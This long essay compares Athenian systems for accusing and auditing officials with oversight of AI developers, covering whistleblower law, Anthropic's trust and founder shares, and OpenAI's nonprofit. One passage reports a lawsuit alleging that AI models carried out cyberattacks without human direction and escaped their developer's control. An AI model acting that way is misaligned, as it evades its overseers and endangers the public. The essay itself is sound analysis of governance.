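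People who knew of a crime but could not prosecute could still inform. In 415 BC, Athens offered rewards of 1,000 and 10,000 drachmas for information about the sacrilege for which it recalled Alcibiades. Andocides, one of the accused, later described what followed. A slave named Andromachus, who testified under a promise of immunity, won the larger reward, and a resident foreigner won the smaller one. Another informer, Dioclides, swore that he had seen about 300 men gathering and named 42 of them. He also said that the conspirators had promised him 12,000 drachmas to keep quiet, more than the city's reward, but had not paid him. The Athenians crowned him as a saviour, then executed him when he confessed that he had lied. According to Andocides, the law gave an informer immunity if he told the truth and death if he lied.

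### The fifth of the votes

A prosecutor faced a smaller risk. If he dropped a public case, or won less than a fifth of the jurors' votes, he owed the city 1,000 drachmas and lost some of his rights. He needed at least 101 votes from a jury of 501 to avoid this penalty. Lyttkens and colleagues put a fourth-century daily wage at 1.5 to 2.5 drachmas, so the fine equaled 400 to 670 days' pay.

Historians disagree about which rights he lost. Hansen's older view is that he could not bring the same type of case again, while Harris argues that he could never bring any public case again. The dispute is partly about two versions of a passage by Theophrastus, Aristotle's successor. An ancient commentary on Demosthenes mentions a loss of rights "such as" the right to bring certain actions, so its list is only examples. A later lexicon gives a similar list without "such as", as if it were complete.

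Harris has the stronger argument. He distrusts the lexicon because another ancient author contradicts its account of impeachment. He also cites Apollodorus, who told his jurors that if he lost he could never bring another public case. Apollodorus had a reason to exaggerate his danger, but experienced jurors would have known the rule. Demosthenes also taunted Aeschines that a heavy defeat would end his career as an accuser, which makes little sense if Aeschines could have switched to another kind of charge.

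If he is right, the fine could ruin a poor accuser, while a rich politician could pay it but still lost his main means of attacking his rivals. Impeachment, the gravest charge in Athens, was an exception, at least on the account Harris prefers, because an accuser who failed badly paid the fine but kept his rights.

The rule did not threaten prosecutors who had a reasonable case. If a quarter of the jurors in the pool would have found the charge convincing, a jury of 501 drawn from that pool would, more than 99 times in 100, have given the prosecutor the 101 votes he needed to avoid the fine. If only a fifth would have found it convincing, his chances were about even. The size of the jury made the outcome predictable, so the fine fell mostly on prosecutors whose charges few people believed.

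The rule also made a prosecutor expensive to buy off. Demosthenes says his enemy Meidias hired a man named Euctemon to charge him with deserting the army. Euctemon posted the charge in public and then dropped it. Demosthenes told the jury he needed no further revenge, because Euctemon had lost his rights by dropping it. But the rule applied only after a man filed a charge, so a blackmailer could still ask for money beforehand without risking the fine.

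### Sycophants

Athenians called a man who prosecuted out of greed or malice a *sykophantes*. In Aristophanes's comedy *Wealth*, produced in 388 BC, a *sykophantes* defends his trade to an honest man, who objects that the city already has officials and jurors to deal with wrongdoers. The *sykophantes* asks who brings the charges. The honest man answers, "Anyone who wishes," and the *sykophantes* replies that he is that person.

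Xenophon reports that Crito, a rich friend of Socrates, complained that people sued him because they expected him to pay rather than go to the trouble of a trial. On Socrates's advice, Crito befriended Archedemus, a poor man who spoke well, and gave him a share of his farm produce. Archedemus investigated one of Crito's accusers, found that the man had committed offences, and prosecuted him until he dropped his case against Crito and paid compensation.

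Historians cannot say how many sycophants there were. Robin Osborne argued in 1990 that "sycophant" was mainly an insult for an unwelcome accuser, that few men could have made a living from prosecution, and that the democracy needed volunteers willing to go to court. David Harvey replied in the same volume that the sources describe a recognisable kind of person, who prosecuted for money, made false charges and dug up old offences. Harris thinks Harvey's reply is decisive. Matthew Christ's 1998 book focused more on the sycophant as a stock villain in speeches and comedies, through whom Athenians argued about the proper use of the courts.

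Athenians certainly used the word "sycophant" loosely. Demosthenes applied it to Aeschines, an established politician who had brought few prosecutions. But the Athenians also passed laws against sycophants, and Aristotle reports that once a year the Assembly heard complaints against up to three citizens and three resident foreigners. The Assembly would not have set aside time for an imaginary offence, though the limit of six complaints a year suggests that it did not expect many serious ones. Harvey was probably right that sycophants existed, and Osborne was probably right that the label does not show how many there were.

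Hyperides told a jury about Tisis, who claimed that an estate worth more than 60 talents belonged to the state. A three-quarters share would have been at least 45 talents, or 270,000 drachmas. A fine of 1,000 drachmas alone would hardly have discouraged a man with even a small chance of winning that much. The jury that heard Tisis's case gave him less than a fifth of its votes, and in cases like his the jurors were a better safeguard than the fine.

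### Who can accuse an AI overseer

Most of the evidence about an AI overseer stays inside companies and institutes, but outsiders can still bring cases. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California court. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies' models carried out cyberattacks without human direction, and that OpenAI took days to discover that its models had escaped in July. Its opening pages rely largely on news reports, so the nonprofits are starting from what the companies have admitted or journalists have found out.

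California's Unfair Competition Law once let anyone sue on behalf of the general public, much as Athens did. In the early 2000s a Beverly Hills law firm used it to sue many car repair shops and restaurants, often over minor violations, and press them for settlements, as the accusers Crito complained of had done in Athens. California's voters narrowed the law in 2004, so a private plaintiff must now have lost money or property to sue.

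California also has the public prosecutor that Athens lacked. *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that in the same month the state's attorney general accused OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. An attorney general can compel a company to hand over documents, which few volunteers can do before a lawsuit. But the same office accepted OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. If the nonprofit's directors failed in their duties, the official best placed to accuse them would be questioning an arrangement the office had accepted.

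### What the law protects

Because outsiders see so little, most accusations will have to start with insiders. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main American law on AI whistleblowers. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee of a leading developer may report a breach of the law to the authorities, including a large developer's false statement about its safety framework or failure to report a serious incident. A smaller group, employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a danger when no law has been broken.

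The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. An employee who foresaw a smaller danger would have no clear protection unless the company was also breaking the law.

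Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and tell the board about the reports every quarter. Employees can use this channel in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" to believe what they report. It does not expressly forbid a company to try to identify the sender of an anonymous report, and it does not clearly protect anyone who goes to the press.

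The table shows how unevenly American law protects the people best placed to accuse an overseer.

| Possible accuser | What they might see | Main protection in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety employee | Results the company kept from its overseers | SB 53, within the limits above |
| Developer's outside director | Colleagues ignoring a warning | None under SB 53, which covers employees |
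| Private auditor's staff | A client softening a report | None under SB 53 if the developer cuts off access |
| Federal government tester | Superiors dropping a finding | The federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees |

These gaps were partly deliberate. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the governor's task force had recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties, before lawmakers bargained with the industry in the final weeks.

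The penalty for retaliation is also small. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for it, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the law's threshold for a large developer, earns $10,000 in under eleven minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is a bigger threat, because a court can award damages and order the company to stop retaliating.

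It is too early to say how many people have used SB 53. The attorney general must begin publishing yearly summaries of whistleblower reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The best-documented recent lawsuit concerns events before the law took effect. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Devin Kim says that a co-founder of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, fired him in September 2025, just before he was to present his safety concerns to the company's leaders. Kim's complaint says that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts. That wording suits California's older whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegality but not those who report danger.

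Congress has considered broader protections for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect private-sector employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not it is illegal. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists the remedies, including reinstatement and double back pay. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a discussion draft, also has a section on retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) compared these proposals in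 August 2026, when none was law.

They found that all three leave out unpaid academics and volunteers who test models, although a company can cut off their access when they find something awkward. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) add that Grassley's bill may not cover contract evaluators or employees who report breaches of state AI law. OpenAI's blueprint also calls for whistleblower protection, but Khan points out that it never defines the "severe risks" that employees could safely report. A court hearing a retaliation case would need that definition.

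European Union law covers more people. Its 2019 whistleblower directive protects employees, former staff, contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, and relatives who might face retaliation. It also protects people who go public if the authorities do not act or the danger is imminent. Under the AI Act, the directive was due to cover breaches of that act from August 2026. But the directive protects only reports of lawbreaking, so someone who discovers a new and lawful danger may be safer in America if Congress passes Grassley's bill.

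### The price of silence

Even a well-protected employee may have signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to do so, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused with nearly $2 million at stake. The company backed down after journalists reported the terms. In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

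A secrecy agreement can silence people even when no court would enforce it. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which found that employees often do not know such terms are void. The AI bills would let a whistleblower defeat the agreement in court, which helps only someone who has already spoken. The American securities regulator has a stronger rule that lets it punish a company for imposing the agreement at all, and it collected $18 million in one case in 2024. Sayidali and colleagues recommend copying that rule and adding a sentence that makes taking back an employee's shares retaliation.

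An Athenian prosecutor lost money only if he failed to persuade a fifth of the jury, whereas Kokotajlo stood to lose far more whether or not he was right.

### Rewards and fines for AI accusers

American law already offers something like the Athenian share. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has cheated the government and keep up to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. Whistleblowers' tips led to nearly $53 billion, or about 70 per cent, of the civil money the government recovered in fraud cases between 1987 and 2023, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*. The firm represents whistleblowers, and the figure does not show how many of their claims were false.

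The best-known evidence on whether rewards encourage false accusations is a 2010 study of large American corporate frauds by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They found that employees exposed a far larger share of the frauds in health care, where rewards were available, than elsewhere, with no sign that rewards led to more frivolous suits. But fraud leaves records, such as invoices, that can be checked. A claim that an AI model is dangerous is harder to disprove, so a reward for it might attract more guesses.

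Rewards also fit AI badly because there is often no money to share. Athens paid accusers a share in property cases, where a conviction produced something to divide. An employee who stops a dangerous release recovers no money. Thirty per cent of SB 53's largest penalty would be $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo risked. A share of the penalty could even encourage delay, because an employee would earn more by waiting until a small breach became a large one. A fixed payment would avoid this, especially if it were larger for early warnings. Protecting the employee's equity and paying their salary while they looked for work would probably matter more than a reward.

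A fine for failed complaints would silence honest employees, because they see only part of the evidence and the company holds the rest. The Athenian threshold, a fifth of the votes, would also work differently with a small panel. Suppose each of five experts independently has a one in four chance of finding a complaint convincing. The complainant needs only one vote, but would get none 24% of the time. Before 501 jurors with the same odds, the complaint would fall short less than 1% of the time.

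An employee who reports a worry is more like the informer Andromachus than a prosecutor. According to Andocides, Athens gave informers immunity if they told the truth and put them to death if they lied. That rule, with a milder punishment, would suit employees better than the rules for prosecutors. But as Andocides states it, the rule made no exception for honest mistakes, which will be common in AI. European law is better on this point because it requires penalties only for people who knowingly report something false.

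A fine makes more sense for organisations that ask a panel to suspend a release. A rival developer could assess a safety report as well as anyone and would profit from the delay, so it resembles an Athenian politician prosecuting an opponent. The rival could deposit a sum that it would lose if a panel unanimously found its challenge baseless. The deposit should rise with the challenger's revenue, because a flat sum large enough to deter a company worth billions would shut out charities.

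Athens penalized accusers who dropped a case, and that rule is worth adapting. An AI company can afford to settle with almost any accuser, and a settlement that ends the investigation leaves the danger in place. Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower needs the consent of the court and the attorney general to withdraw. A panel on AI could go further and finish its inquiry into an overseer even after the accuser has settled.

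## The people nobody audited

Several hundred jurors heard an Athenian accuser's case, and nobody could prosecute them for how they voted. Citizens voting in the Assembly had the same protection. Every chain of oversight ends with people whom nobody oversees, because adding another overseer only moves the end of the chain. In Athens it ended with these two large groups of citizens, while at the leading AI companies it ends with a few trustees, founders or directors.

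### The vote that carried no risk

Aeschines told a jury that nobody in Athens who had taken part in public affairs escaped giving an account. Matthew Landauer, in *Accountability and Unaccountability in Athenian Democracy*, points out that the jurors themselves were exempt. The exemption covered only how a citizen voted. A citizen who proposed a decree risked a challenge for illegality, and a juror who sold his vote risked execution. But a juror who convicted an innocent man out of spite, or who had not listened to the defence, never had to explain himself.

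When the people regretted a decision, they blamed whoever had recommended it. After the execution of the Arginusae generals, they prosecuted Callixenus and four others, but none of the citizens who had voted with them. Thucydides writes that when Athenians learned in 413 BC that they had lost their whole force in Sicily, they turned on the politicians who had urged the expedition, as if they had not voted for it themselves.

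Oligarchies audited their officials too, so audits alone did not make a city democratic. In Athens, ordinary citizens judged officials, the law gave these citizens wide discretion, and they answered to nobody for their verdicts. Landauer thinks this asymmetry between officials and their judges was "the central fact" of Athenian accountability.

Other scholars had noticed this exception but made little of it. Jon Elster called it a gap in the system, and Jennifer Roberts observed that "a man could be impeached for giving bad advice, but not for taking it". Peter Euben and Elizabeth Markovits thought it mattered less because Athenians answered to each other informally, through oaths, gossip and the theatre among other ways, and took turns judging and being judged. The turn-taking is their best point, because about half of the citizens over thirty sat on the Council at some time and faced its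 audit. But a councillor answered only for his year in office, never for his votes as a juror, so Landauer is right to treat the exception as large.

### The people as tyrant

In Herodotus's history, a Persian nobleman attacks monarchy because a king can do as he likes without giving an account, and prefers majority rule because its officials face audits. Critics of Athens could make the same objection to the people, who also ruled without giving an account.

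In Aristophanes' *Wasps*, a comedy of 422 BC, Philocleon, an old man addicted to jury service, boasts that a juror is as powerful as any king. If a dying man has left his daughter and her inheritance to a husband of his choice, the jurors ignore the will and give her to whoever persuades them. Nobody can call them to account for it, "a power not given to anyone else", in Landauer's translation. His son thinks Philocleon is a servant who believes he is the master. He calculates that six thousand jurors at three obols a day for 300 days cost 150 talents, out of a public revenue of nearly 2,000, and says the politicians who flatter the jurors help themselves to the rest.

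In Thucydides' account of the second debate on Mytilene, Diodotus, who spoke against the massacre, complained that speakers had to answer for their advice while their listeners did not. If both suffered equally for a mistake, he said, the listeners would judge more carefully. Aristotle went further in the *Politics*, writing that where decrees override the laws, the people become a single monarch made up of many men and rule like a tyrant. That describes the Arginusae trial fairly well, but it is less fair to the Athens of Aristotle's own day, which had put laws above decrees and gave defendants a court with a fixed time to speak.

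Landauer considers several ways Athenians might have justified leaving voters unaudited. They could have argued that calling thousands of people to account was impractical, that a large group might judge better than one person, or that the people were sovereign, with nobody above them. He thinks the most promising justification is that a juror was an *idiotes*, a private citizen and amateur with very little power of his own.

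Arithmetic supports this. If 501 jurors vote independently and each is equally likely to vote either way, one juror's vote decides the case about once in 28 trials. If each juror has a 55% chance of voting for one particular side, it decides the case about once in 350. A single juror could therefore seldom satisfy a grudge, but he also had little reason to pay attention, because his laziness seldom did any harm. Landauer accepts that the defence is weak, because men who had almost no power individually could together put six generals to death.

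### Judging under an imagined eye

Farid Abdel-Nour and Brad L. Cook argue in *How Athenians Managed the Political Unaccountability of Citizens* that Athenians knew their citizens were politically unaccountable and contained the problem. Citizens had to justify their decisions to an imagined authority, as if someone could call them to account. Different practices put them under the gaze of other citizens, the gods, or an audience in their own minds.

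Surviving court speeches appeal to spectators, the gods, and the jurors' families. Spectators stood around the court, and speakers pointed to them. Demosthenes reminded jurors, who had sworn an oath, that no litigant would know how each of them had voted but the gods would. Apollodorus, prosecuting a woman for living illegally as a citizen's wife, asked the jurors what they would tell their own wives and daughters if they acquitted her. Those women could not vote, but he expected the prospect of their questions to sway the jury.

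It is hard to tell how well this worked. A juror who feared the gods may have listened more carefully, but the men who most needed restraint were probably the least afraid. A juror could also lie to his wife about his vote, because the ballot was secret. By the 320s each juror received two bronze discs, one with a hollow axle for the accuser and one with a solid axle for the defendant. He covered the ends of the axles with his finger and thumb so that nobody could see which was which, then dropped the disc that counted into a bronze urn and the other into a wooden one. By choosing secret over open voting, the Athenians made jurors harder for spectators to shame, but also harder to buy or frighten.

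Large juries, selection by lot and the secret ballot protected jurors from outsiders, but they did not protect a defendant against an interest that all the jurors shared. In one of Lysias's speeches, the accuser recalls other prosecutors telling jurors that their pay would run out unless they convicted. A confiscated estate of ten talents would have paid all 6,000 jurors for 20 days. That was only ten drachmas each, but it gave every juror on the panel the same reason to convict.

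### The Thirty

Athens had tried open voting under the Thirty, the oligarchy Sparta backed in 404 BC. Lysias describes the Council judging the regime's opponents while the Thirty sat on the presiding benches. Councillors put their ballots on tables in front of the Thirty instead of into urns, and defendants had little hope of acquittal.

Under pressure from the Spartan commander Lysander, the Assembly had appointed the Thirty to draft laws for a new constitution. They kept postponing the laws and chose the Council and the other officials themselves. They began by executing notorious sycophants, which Aristotle says pleased the city. Then they turned on rich men, resident foreigners and rivals. By the end they had killed at least 1,500 people. They drew up a list of 3,000 citizens who could not be put to death without a vote of the Council. When Theramenes, one of the Thirty, objected to the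 killings, their leader Critias struck his name off the list and had him executed.

Lane's *The Idea of Accountable Office in Ancient Greece and Beyond* (2019) argues that the Thirty ruled largely without holding the regular offices, whose holders were audited. They were *syngrapheis* (drafters), a role that had previously involved preparing a text on a particular subject and carried no power to command. They left the regular offices to other men and told those men what to do. Lane suggests that the oligarchs may have learned this from the events of 411, when Theramenes held office under the Four Hundred and then broke with them.

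Lane acknowledges that the argument rests partly on what the sources leave out. The historian Peter Krentz named three men who sat on the Council under the Thirty, none of whom belonged to the Thirty. This is weak support, because even if all thirty had held seats among the 500, three councillors picked at random would have included none of them about 83 per cent of the time. Lysias also speaks of one of the Thirty being established "in office", which Lane attributes to loose everyday language. That may be right, but Lysias was addressing people who had lived under the regime.

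An army of exiles under Thrasybulus defeated the Thirty in 403, and the two sides agreed terms, which Aristotle preserves. Supporters of the oligarchy could move to Eleusis, a town on the coast west of Athens, and govern themselves there. An amnesty barred anyone from pursuing others over past wrongs, except men who had killed or wounded someone with their own hands. It excluded the Thirty, the boards of ten that had served or replaced them, and the Eleven, who ran the prison, but any of these men could gain its protection by submitting to an audit. On the usual reading, those who had governed in the city would face judges who owned taxable property, so that they would not be tried by poor men they had wronged.

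Scholars disagree about what this audit was. Carawan describes it as the basic rule that officers must face an accounting, and Adriaan Lanni calls it the standard procedure for every outgoing official. Lane thinks both are mistaken, because the Thirty had not been officials in the normal sense and the settlement imposed on them a duty they had avoided. The list of exclusions does not settle the question, because it names the Thirty alongside the Eleven, who had always faced audits. But Lane's reading better explains why the agreement had to name the Thirty. Under a rule that covered only officials, they could have argued that they had never been officials.

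Few of the Thirty accepted the offer of an audit. Three had died in the fighting, and most of the rest, perhaps all, went to Eleusis, which stayed independent for about two years until the Athenians retook it by force. The only possible record of an audit of one of the Thirty is Lysias's speech against Eratosthenes, whom he accused of arresting his brother Polemarchus and sending him to his death. Historians do not know the verdict, or even whether Lysias delivered the speech. Rhinon, one of the ten who had replaced the Thirty, had helped to make peace, and he presented his accounts to the restored democracy. Nobody complained, and the citizens promptly elected him general.

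Nobody in Athens could make the Thirty submit to an audit while they ruled, and they became subject to one only after they had lost a war.

### Two special shares at Anthropic

Anthropic's shareholders can do little to control the company. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, two bodies that each hold a single special share have most of the control. The company went public in November 2026 at $83 a share (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

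The first is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects and can remove a majority of the directors. In October, four of its five seats were held by Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national-security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the arrangements should insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms but elect their own successors, according to loops.

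The second body is a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders. Its share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the other directors. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days, so five of the seven would have to leave. Until then, each departure gives the remaining founders more power. A majority now takes four founders, but if only three remained, two people would control most of the votes at a company worth about $1.5 trillion.

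After that, shareholders would gain less than they might expect. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board would split into three groups whose three-year terms end in different years. The trust would still choose most of the directors, because its share does not expire.

The trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders elect three, but the founders have some influence over one of the trust's four seats. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, describes this "designated" seat. If the trust fills it, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to an employee vote. The trust and the founders each elect three of the other six directors, so the designated director could decide any vote in which the two groups oppose each other.

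Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee. Stock-exchange rules normally require independent directors there, but KSL explains that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which is exempt. The exemption, which Anthropic has because of the trust, thus helps a founder contest the trust's choice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

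The trust can also weaken itself by doing nothing. It has the right to choose a majority of the board, but one of its seats was empty from May 2026 until at least late October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, with the chief executive breaking ties under the charter that loops described that month.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. If a release went badly wrong, they could truthfully say that they had only chosen the people who approved it. The Thirty could have said something similar about the Council. The trustees otherwise have nothing in common with the Thirty, but Athenian law defined offices carefully so that people with the power to choose decision-makers could not give this answer.

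### Who can change the trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the last overseer only if nobody can abolish it. Lawyers who helped design it wrote in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could amend its powers, as a safeguard against the trustees. The required majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. In June 2026, Fortune still reported that investors could end it.

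By early October the terms were still secret. loops found nothing in Anthropic's charter that let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which the company had not published. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also complained that the terms were undisclosed. An Athenian, by contrast, could look up the law under which a board held office.

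The public offering also changed who can form a supermajority. If the old rule survives and the founders' share counts towards it, nobody can amend the trust without the founders. They would also need about a third of the public's votes to reach two-thirds, or about 70 per cent of the public's votes to reach 85 per cent. If their share does not count, the other investors decide, and they would profit from a more lenient board. In both cases, the people with power over the trustees own stock in the company the trustees are supposed to restrain.

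Outsiders have one narrow way to challenge Anthropic's directors. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest against profit. In a listed company of this kind, shareholders who together own 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less, can sue to enforce this duty. They resemble Athens's volunteer prosecutors, except that they must own enough shares to qualify. They would rarely win, because directors meet the duty by making an informed, disinterested decision that a sensible person could have made.

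### Attorneys general, voters and soldiers

OpenAI's chain of accountability is longer, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware can hold the nonprofit that controls the company to the conditions they set in October 2025. Both attorneys general are elected, so in principle the chain ends with the voters of the two states. Those voters are numerous, vote in secret and gain little from any one decision about OpenAI.

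Those voters choose an attorney general every four years on a record in which OpenAI is a small part, and most of them will never learn what the nonprofit's directors knew about a particular model. The conditions can also change without a vote. An expert told Fortune in June that OpenAI might ask for a looser agreement if its structure got in the way of going public.

The nonprofit funds its charitable work from its stake in the company. It received this stake, about 26 per cent and then worth about $130 billion, in the restructuring. Its directors do not keep the money themselves, but blocking a profitable model would leave the charity with less money, and a director may sincerely believe that the charity does more good than the delay would.

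Governments have another kind of conflict of interest, because they buy AI as well as oversee it. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for mass surveillance at home or for fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A court ruled on 27 August that this was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The ruling shows that a judge can restrain a government that punishes a developer for being too strict, but it would be harder to stop a government from rewarding a developer for being too lax, since neither side would sue and the military could keep the arrangement secret.

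### A crowd or a few

The table compares the final judges in these systems.

| Final judge | Size | How the members change | What one member gains from a single decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athenian court | 501 or more | A new draw for each court day | Three obols in pay, whatever the verdict |
| The Thirty | 30 | No fixed term; the 3,000 citizens on their list deposed them after a defeat | Confiscated property, and staying in power |
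| Anthropic's trust | 5 seats | Trustees elect their successors | No direct financial gain |
| Anthropic's founders | 7 | They leave the founders' company | Possibly billions of dollars |
| Voters in California and Delaware | Millions | Gradually, as people come of age, move or die | Very little |

Each founder owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the price on 20 November. A release that raised the price by 10 per cent would make each of them about $2.1 billion richer, or about $430 million after the 80 per cent of their equity they have each pledged to give away. The founders may still judge honestly, and some have staked their reputations on doing so, but outsiders could not tell an honest approval from a self-interested one.

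The case for ending the chain of oversight with a large and changing body is that no member can gain much by abusing its power. Bribing one juror in 501 would rarely change the verdict. On a board of five, a single member casts the deciding vote more than a third of the time if each of the others is equally likely to vote either way. Athenian jurors also went home after the verdict, with no post to protect and no successors to choose. An AI developer could not spend years cultivating the members of a similar body.

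The case for a small, permanent body is that its trustees can read secret test results, learn from earlier mistakes and act within hours. Their names are public, so newspapers can criticise them and courts can summon them, while the Athenian citizens who condemned the generals remain anonymous. Trustees can also stand up to a crowd. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, the crowd was the company's own employees, many of whom had shares to sell. Having many people decide helps only when their interests differ or are too small to matter, which is not true of a company's employees and shareholders.

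Anthropic's trust is a compromise between the two. It is small and lasting, but its members have no direct financial stake. That removes the worst motive but leaves pride, loyalty to the people who invited them, and the habit of agreeing with one another. Because trustees choose new trustees, a group that grew too friendly with the company could stay that way for decades. Andy Hall's comparison of Anthropic with a benevolent king also applies to the trust, even though the trust is a committee.

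A large body could judge the trustees without taking over their work. Lane proposed in 2024 that boards of citizen auditors, chosen by lot after basic screening, should hold inquiries into the performance of public officials. The officials would have to attend and answer questions, and the public could submit complaints. A similar board could ask a company's trustees whether they had filled vacancies on time, which warnings they had received, and why they had kept or removed each director. A developer is unlikely to volunteer for this, so a legislature would have to require it, and the trust agreement would have to be public first. Like Athenian jurors, the citizen auditors would answer to nobody for their verdict, but they would disband after giving it, and none of them could use it to keep a post.

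## How well the Athenian system worked as a whole

A legislature that set up boards of citizen auditors, as Lane proposes, would borrow from the Athenian system, whose overall record historians still dispute. They can judge the system by how long the democracy lasted, how honest its officials were, how well it made decisions, how much time its controls took, and how many people died because of them.

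### Survival

Athens was a democracy from 508 to 322 BC, apart from about two years of oligarchy. *Democratic Collapse and Recovery in Ancient Athens (413-403 BCE)* (Carugati and Ober, 2023) traces the collapse of 411 to a flaw in the fifth-century constitution. No other body could check the Assembly's lawmaking, nobody archived its decisions systematically, and no clear rule settled which decision prevailed when two conflicted. A simple majority could therefore break any promise the city had made. After the disaster in Sicily in 413, rich Athenians were paying for much of the war and could not tell how much more the Assembly would take. Oligarchs exploited their fear, and by murdering leading democrats they led other citizens to overestimate the size of the conspiracy.

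Carugati and Ober credit the lawmaking reforms of 403 with the eighty stable years that followed. Athens lost a war against its allies in the 350s and a decisive battle against Macedon in 338, and many rich men still disliked the democracy, but nobody overthrew it from within.

This is suggestive, but historians have very few collapses to compare. The Assembly gave up power in 404 while surrounded by Spartan soldiers, so only the collapse of 411, after about 97 years of democracy, was mainly the Athenians' own doing. If such collapses happened at random about once every 97 years, Athens would have had a 44 per cent chance of getting through the eighty years after the reforms without one, even if the reforms had changed nothing. The Thirty had also discredited oligarchy, which may have helped the democracy last.

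A contributor to Liberty Matters (2025), an online forum on political ideas, argues that the democracy would probably have failed even if Athens had won the war with Sparta, because its constitution was already crumbling. Carugati and Ober also see signs of weakness before the Sicilian expedition, but the democracy recovered after Athens lost its empire and lasted well into the fourth century, which counts against the prediction. Macedon ended it in 322 by defeating Athens in war, and auditing officials could not have made the city strong enough to match a much larger kingdom.

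Carugati and Ober also describe the years after 403 as a long period of economic growth, although Athens had lost the imperial revenue that paid for its splendour in the fifth century. Laws that were harder to change may have reassured lenders and traders. Athens also had silver mines and a busy harbour, and historians cannot tell how well it would have done with the same advantages but worse institutions.

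### Honesty

The largest body of evidence concerns bribery. Conover's *Rethinking Anti-Corruption Reforms* uses lists by the historians Claire Taylor and Ryszard Kulesza to count 54 bribery trials, some more certain than others, nearly all between 430 and 322 BC. At least 36 ended in conviction. Surviving Greek literature from the democracy contains about 450 accusations of bribery, one for every twelve pages. Conover estimates that 6 to 10 per cent of major officials stood trial for bribery and that the courts convicted about half of them.

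The total counts each defendant separately, so a single episode can distort it. Nine of the 36 convictions are of the treasurers in Antiphon's speech, and their story may not be true. Without them, the conviction rate falls from 67 to 60 per cent.

These figures show how often Athenians accused each other, which is a poor guide to how often officials took bribes. Taylor's *Bribery in Athenian Politics Part II* (2001), quoted by Conover, concluded that there was "not so much a bribery culture, more an accusation of bribery culture". In 23 of the 24 well-attested cases where historians know both sides, the accuser was a political rival. Athenian law also defined bribery by its result, as giving or taking gifts "to the harm of the people". Foreign hosts customarily gave presents to envoys, so an ordinary present could become a crime if the treaty was unpopular. Conover thinks accusers usually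 waited until the public was angry enough to make conviction likely, which would raise the conviction rate whether or not the defendants were guilty.

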